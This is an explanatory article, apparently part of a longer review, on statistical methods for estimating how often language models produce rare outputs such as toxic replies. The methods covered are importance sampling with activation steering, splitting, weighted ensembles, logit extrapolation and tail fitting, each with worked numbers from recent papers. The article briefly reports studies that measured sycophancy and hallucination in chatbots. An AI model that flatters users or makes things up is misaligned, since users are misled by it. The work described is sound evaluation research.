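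An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run if the weights vary widely. Suppose that "Get lost" accounts for only half of the true value of 0.00001, and a courteous insult for the other half. The proposal still generates "Get lost" with a probability of 0.02, but generates the courteous insult with a probability of only 0.00001. Their weights are then 0.00025 and 0.5, respectively. In about 99 of every 100 runs of 1,000 draws, the courteous insult never appears, and the estimate is about 0.000005, half the true value. In the remaining run, it appears once and adds 0.5/1,000, so the estimate is about 0.0005, fifty times the true value.

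The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, doesn't reveal this problem. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it indicates how many equally weighted hits would be as informative. In the 99 runs that miss the courteous insult, the effective sample size is about 20, which looks adequate. It falls to about 1 only in the run that includes the insult.

The weights vary more for long replies because the ratios for the individual tokens multiply. If the proposal makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely than the chatbot does, the reply's weight is about 1/130.

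Angell and colleagues build their proposal by activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text (its activations). They average the activations over examples with the unwanted behaviour and over examples without it, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it writes. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they mix the steered model's probabilities for each token with the original's. If the original has a 10% share in the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 10. They also switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens, which makes every later ratio exactly 1. They use a trial run to choose the strength of the steering, the mixture and the switching point.

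The best proposal would produce only toxic replies, in the same proportions as the chatbot does. Every weight would then equal the probability the researcher wants to know, so nobody can build this proposal without already knowing that probability.

Angell and colleagues' most relevant tests measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up); they did not test toxicity. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted if both ratings were at least 50. The coherence requirement helps exclude nonsense produced by a steered model.

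The researchers compared the estimates with reference values from 10,000 ordinary samples per question. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination. Across all their tests, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 samples can't confirm a probability of one in 100,000, and the researchers chose leading questions because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of triggering either trait. So their results for these two traits are good evidence that the method works for uncommon behaviour, but not for behaviour as rare as an insult from a modern assistant.

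### Splitting

Splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose that one prompt in ten gets a reply that scores above 0.01, that one in ten of those gets a reply above 0.05, and so on through five levels, the last at 0.9. The probability of a score above 0.9 is then 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

The researcher starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 whose replies score highest. The researcher then makes small random changes to these prompts to produce a new set of 1,000, rejecting any change that lowers the score below the first level. The top 100 of the new set are the starting point for the next level. A further rule for accepting changes ensures that common prompts still appear more often than rare ones within each set.

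Five levels require about 5,000 replies. If the prompts at each level were independent, the final estimate would have a relative error of about 21%. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million replies to match that. The real error is larger, because each new set is derived from only 100 prompts and resembles them.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to prompts. Small changes are hard to define for text, so the method starts from a random point in a space with relatively few dimensions and uses a fixed formula to turn it into a list of tokens. Moving the point slightly gives a similar prompt. The tokens come from a separate open model, so the method only needs to send prompts to the model under test and read its replies. The researchers used it on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with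 as few as 200 replies per estimate.

Eshra and colleagues looked for extremely long and extremely repetitive replies, not for toxicity. Their probabilities apply only to prompts that the formula produces, and they changed substantially when a different open model supplied the tokens. They therefore call the results controlled reference measures rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Researchers could use the method to compare the toxicity of two chatbots on the same artificial prompts, but not to establish how often either one insults its users.

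### Weighted ensembles and twisted sequential Monte Carlo

The weighted-ensemble method applies a similar idea to unfinished replies. Physicists have used it since the 1990s to simulate rare events such as two proteins binding, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models.

Suppose the chatbot starts 100 replies to the same prompt, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 96 of them look polite and 4 look hostile. The researcher wants 50 in each group, so she drops some polite replies and copies the hostile ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so each polite reply now has a weight of 0.96/50, or 0.0192, and each hostile reply has a weight of 0.04/50, or 0.0008. The chatbot then continues every reply separately, so identical copies can end differently. After several rounds, the estimate is the total weight of the finished replies that score above the threshold.

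The chatbot generates every token with its normal probabilities, and each group's total weight stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is therefore correct on average however the replies are grouped, although poor grouping makes it vary more.

Liu and colleagues first group unfinished replies by the model's activations, because the first few words often give no sign of what will follow. They switch to grouping by toxicity score later.

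*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applied twisted sequential Monte Carlo to language models. This method also works on unfinished replies, but it changes the probability of the next token. It uses a learned "twist" function, which indicates how likely an unfinished reply is to end up toxic. Suppose a reply currently has a 0.2% chance of ending up toxic. The word "idiot" has a 0.1% chance of coming next and would raise the chance of a toxic ending to 90%. A perfect twist function would raise the word's probability to 0.001 × 0.9 / 0.002, or 45%. The method also copies unfinished replies that look likely to end up toxic, drops others, and uses weights to correct for all these changes. A real twist function is only approximate, and researchers have to train one for the behaviour they want to find.

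### A test on toxic stories

Liu and colleagues compared these methods using TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. In one test, the prompt described a girl who finds a huge old cabinet in the living room and tries to open it. ToxiGuardrail, an open toxicity classifier, scored the completed stories.

To get a reference value, the researchers generated 1,048,576 stories by ordinary sampling. Thirteen were above the threshold, a rate of 1.24 per 100,000. Each method was then limited to 14,336 samples per run. The table gives results per 100,000 stories. The last row is a calculation of what ordinary sampling would achieve with the same number of samples.

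| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped at random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
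| Ordinary sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |

(The paper gives 40 runs per method, but shares such as 2.9% and 5.9% are impossible with 40 runs and would fit 34.)

Liu and colleagues compare the averages with the reference value and find errors of 4% for the weighted ensemble that starts with activations, 10% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 35% for importance sampling. These differences are too small to rank the methods. The reference value is based on only 13 hits, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 2.12 per 100,000, and the averages are also uncertain because the runs vary so much.

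The standard deviations are more informative. According to Liu and colleagues, the best weighted ensemble in the table is 2.16 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, so its 14,336 samples give the same precision as about 31,000 ordinary ones. They don't report this figure for the two competing methods, but the same formula gives 0.47 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 0.63 for importance sampling. On this prompt, both were less precise than ordinary sampling with the same number of samples.

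Even with the best method, the error of a single run is typically larger than the true value. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 3.7 million samples, compared with 8 million for ordinary sampling. The method's clearer advantage is that it almost always finds outputs that score above the threshold. Most runs of ordinary sampling would find none and estimate zero, whereas 77% of the stories at the end of a weighted-ensemble run scored above the threshold.

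In a second test, the researchers checked whether samples drawn for one threshold can be reused for another. The prompt began a story about a rhinoceros in a forest. The researchers set up every method for a threshold of 5 on ToxiGuardrail's scale, which isn't limited to the range from 0 to 1, then reused the samples to estimate how many stories score at least 3.

| Method | Estimate per 100,000 at threshold 5 | Estimate per 100,000 at threshold 3 |
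|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4.39 | 28.9 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.72 | 11.3 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 4.53 | 12.1 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by score | 4.41 | 33.0 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then score | 4.23 | 28.5 |

At the lower threshold, the two methods that rely on a proposal gave estimates less than half the true rate. They had learned to produce stories that score above 5, so they seldom produced milder ones. The reference value at this threshold is based on about 300 stories, so this result is much more reliable than the first. It favours weighted ensembles for reporting how a toxicity rate changes with the threshold.

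These methods also differ in the access they require. Activation steering and grouping by activations need the model's internals, which companies rarely share. Grouping by score needs only a way to make the chatbot continue an unfinished reply.

### Extrapolating from activations and logits

Wu and Hilton also tested two methods that, unlike those described so far, don't need to find examples of the rare output. A model gives each candidate for the next token a raw score, called a logit, and chooses the candidate with the highest one. Even if a certain token is never chosen in a sample, the researcher can measure how close its logit came to the highest.

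The simpler method records the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit for many random inputs, fits a bell curve to the gaps, and uses it to calculate how often the gap would reach zero. The other method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activations from which the model computes its logits. Each is divided into a part that pushes towards the rare token and a remainder, and the first part from one input is then combined with the remainder from another. This creates about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 inputs, and the estimate is the share in which the rare token has the highest logit. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

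Wu and Hilton tested these methods and two forms of importance sampling on models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or Python code. For each kind, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They calculated the reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs and limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model. Both forms of importance sampling did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number.

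Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because searching for examples can be hopeless. They describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. No search would find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to work out by treating the codes as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test to show that the best method depends on how one penalises errors. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *q*, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

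*p*/*q* − log(*p*/*q*) − 1.

Wu and Hilton's penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A researcher who doesn't yet know the true probabilities can't do this. Parulekar and Liu's penalty stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

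They also propose a method that applies splitting to activations instead of prompts. When the penalty was about equal for overestimates and underestimates, this method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When the penalty was much larger for underestimates, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release might prefer that tendency, but someone comparing the toxicity of two chatbots would not. The reference values are noisy for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

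None of these experiments measured toxicity. The rare event was always a single token, whereas an insult can take many forms and depend on a whole paragraph.

### The shape of the tail

Extreme-value methods extrapolate from the scores themselves. The researcher takes all scores above a high cut-off, such as the top 5%, and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. The standard curve gives the chance that a score above the cut-off exceeds it by more than *y* as

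(1 + ξ*y*/σ)<sup>−1/ξ</sup>,

where σ sets the scale and ξ, called the tail index, sets the shape. If ξ is zero, the chance falls exponentially. If ξ is positive, extreme scores are much more common, and if it is negative, there is a maximum score. With σ equal to 1, the chance of exceeding the cut-off by more than 10 is about 1 in 22,000 when ξ is 0 but 1 in 36 when ξ is 0.5. A small error in the tail index can therefore ruin an extrapolation.

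In principle, two chatbots could have the same average toxicity and the same average score among their worst tenth of replies but different tail indexes. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the tail index adds information beyond those two averages. Four open language models each continued 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts once, and Detoxify scored the continuations. Zhou set the main rules in advance, including the minimum sample size and the smallest difference that would count (0.10).

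In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to the input of Qwen2.5-3B seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The top 5% of the pilot contained only 100 scores for each version, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.26. The curve fitted to the pilot data had nevertheless passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 scores above the cut-off per model, or about 31,400 prompts.

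The larger sample also exposed a problem with Detoxify's scores, which can't exceed 1 and are just below that for many clearly toxic texts. For the model Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the scores in the top 1% were above 0.9. Its tail index was 1.21 with a cut-off at the top 5% but −1.01 at the top 1%, so the same scores seemed to have either a very heavy tail or a firm maximum, depending on the cut-off.

Zhou fixed this by converting each score *s* to its logit, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has no upper limit. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. On this scale, the curve fitted the top 1% of scores for all four models, and their tail indexes were between −0.18 and 0, so the apparent heavy tails had come from the upper limit on Detoxify's scores.

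The choice of cut-off could produce a false result. At the top 3%, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B appeared to differ by 0.139, but no pair of models passed the tests at the other four cut-offs. Zhou rejected this difference because Qwen's index changed too much when the cut-off moved slightly.

No pair of models passed all of Zhou's tests, but this is limited evidence against the tail index because only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had averages similar enough for a fair comparison. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10, and Zhou's rules would miss a true difference of exactly 0.10 about half the time. The study gives stronger evidence that small samples and bounded scores can make models appear to differ when they don't.

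### Checking what the hits contain

When these methods are applied to toxicity, they estimate how often the classifier flags a reply, which can differ from how often a reply is toxic. Suppose that in every million chatbot replies, the classifier correctly flags one abusive reply and wrongly flags nine harsh but harmless reviews. A perfect rare-event method would estimate a rate of ten in a million with a tiny margin of error, but nine of those ten flags would be false positives, and drawing more samples would not correct this.

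Wu and Hilton mention a similar difficulty with searching for catastrophic behaviour across a very wide range of inputs. They write that avoiding false positives would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could never meet it by accident. Toxicity scorers are far less strict than that, since an honest review can get a high score by accident.

The search can also favour outputs that the scorer wrongly rates as toxic. If developers have trained a chatbot not to insult people but still let it criticise their work, a slight push towards higher scores will probably produce blunt reviews long before it produces abuse. A method that adjusts its proposal according to the hits would then generate more blunt reviews. The weights correct for this in a long enough run, but in a short one the abuse may never appear, like the courteous insult in the earlier example.

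A high score doesn't distinguish the cases either. Zhou prints three continuations that Detoxify scored above 0.995: a fictional speaker announcing a murder, a quoted argument between passengers and a driver, and a football supporter swearing about a club's defeats. Zhou calls all three toxic, and they would also count as toxic under a codebook that includes profanity. The supporter's complaint might not count under one that exempts criticism, yet its score is within 0.001 of the murder text's.

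The remedy is to have people read the hits and to weight each label by the hit's sampling weight:

estimated toxicity = (1/*n*) × sum over the hits of (weight × label),

where the label is 1 if readers call the reply toxic and 0 if they don't. Suppose 1,000 draws from a proposal produce 20 hits, as follows.

| What readers find | Hits | Weight of each hit | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
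| Harsh but harmless review | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.000009 |
| Abuse | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

The scorer's estimate is 0.00001. Half of the hits are abuse, so a researcher who ignored the weights would halve this to 0.000005. The correct figure is 0.000001, because the abusive hits have much lower weights than the harsh reviews. The proposal's rate, divided by the chatbot's, was far higher for abuse than for harsh reviews.

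If there are too many hits to read, the researcher can draw a random sample with probabilities proportional to the hits' weights, then multiply the scorer's estimate by the unweighted share that readers call toxic. If readers call 20 of 200 toxic, the estimate shrinks to about 10% of its value, with a plausible range of 6% to 15%. The range will be wider for a weighted ensemble, where many hits share the same beginning and differ only in their endings. Taking hits from separate runs reduces this problem.

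Checking flagged replies by hand can't find toxic replies that score below the threshold. Ruling out a rate of one toxic reply in 100,000 among the unflagged replies would require reading about 300,000 of them, chosen at random.

Some studies don't need human readers because a computer can verify the event exactly. Wu and Hilton check which token has the highest logit, as do Parulekar and Liu, and Eshra and colleagues measure length and repetition. Liu and colleagues and Angell and colleagues depend on a scorer or judge, and neither paper's main text reports that people read the hits and corrected the estimates. Angell and colleagues acknowledge the judge's mistakes as a possible source of error.

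A first check of the toxic stories would take only a few minutes, because the reference value for the cabinet prompt comes from 13 stories. If readers found six of them harmless, the rate would fall from 1.24 to 0.67 per 100,000.
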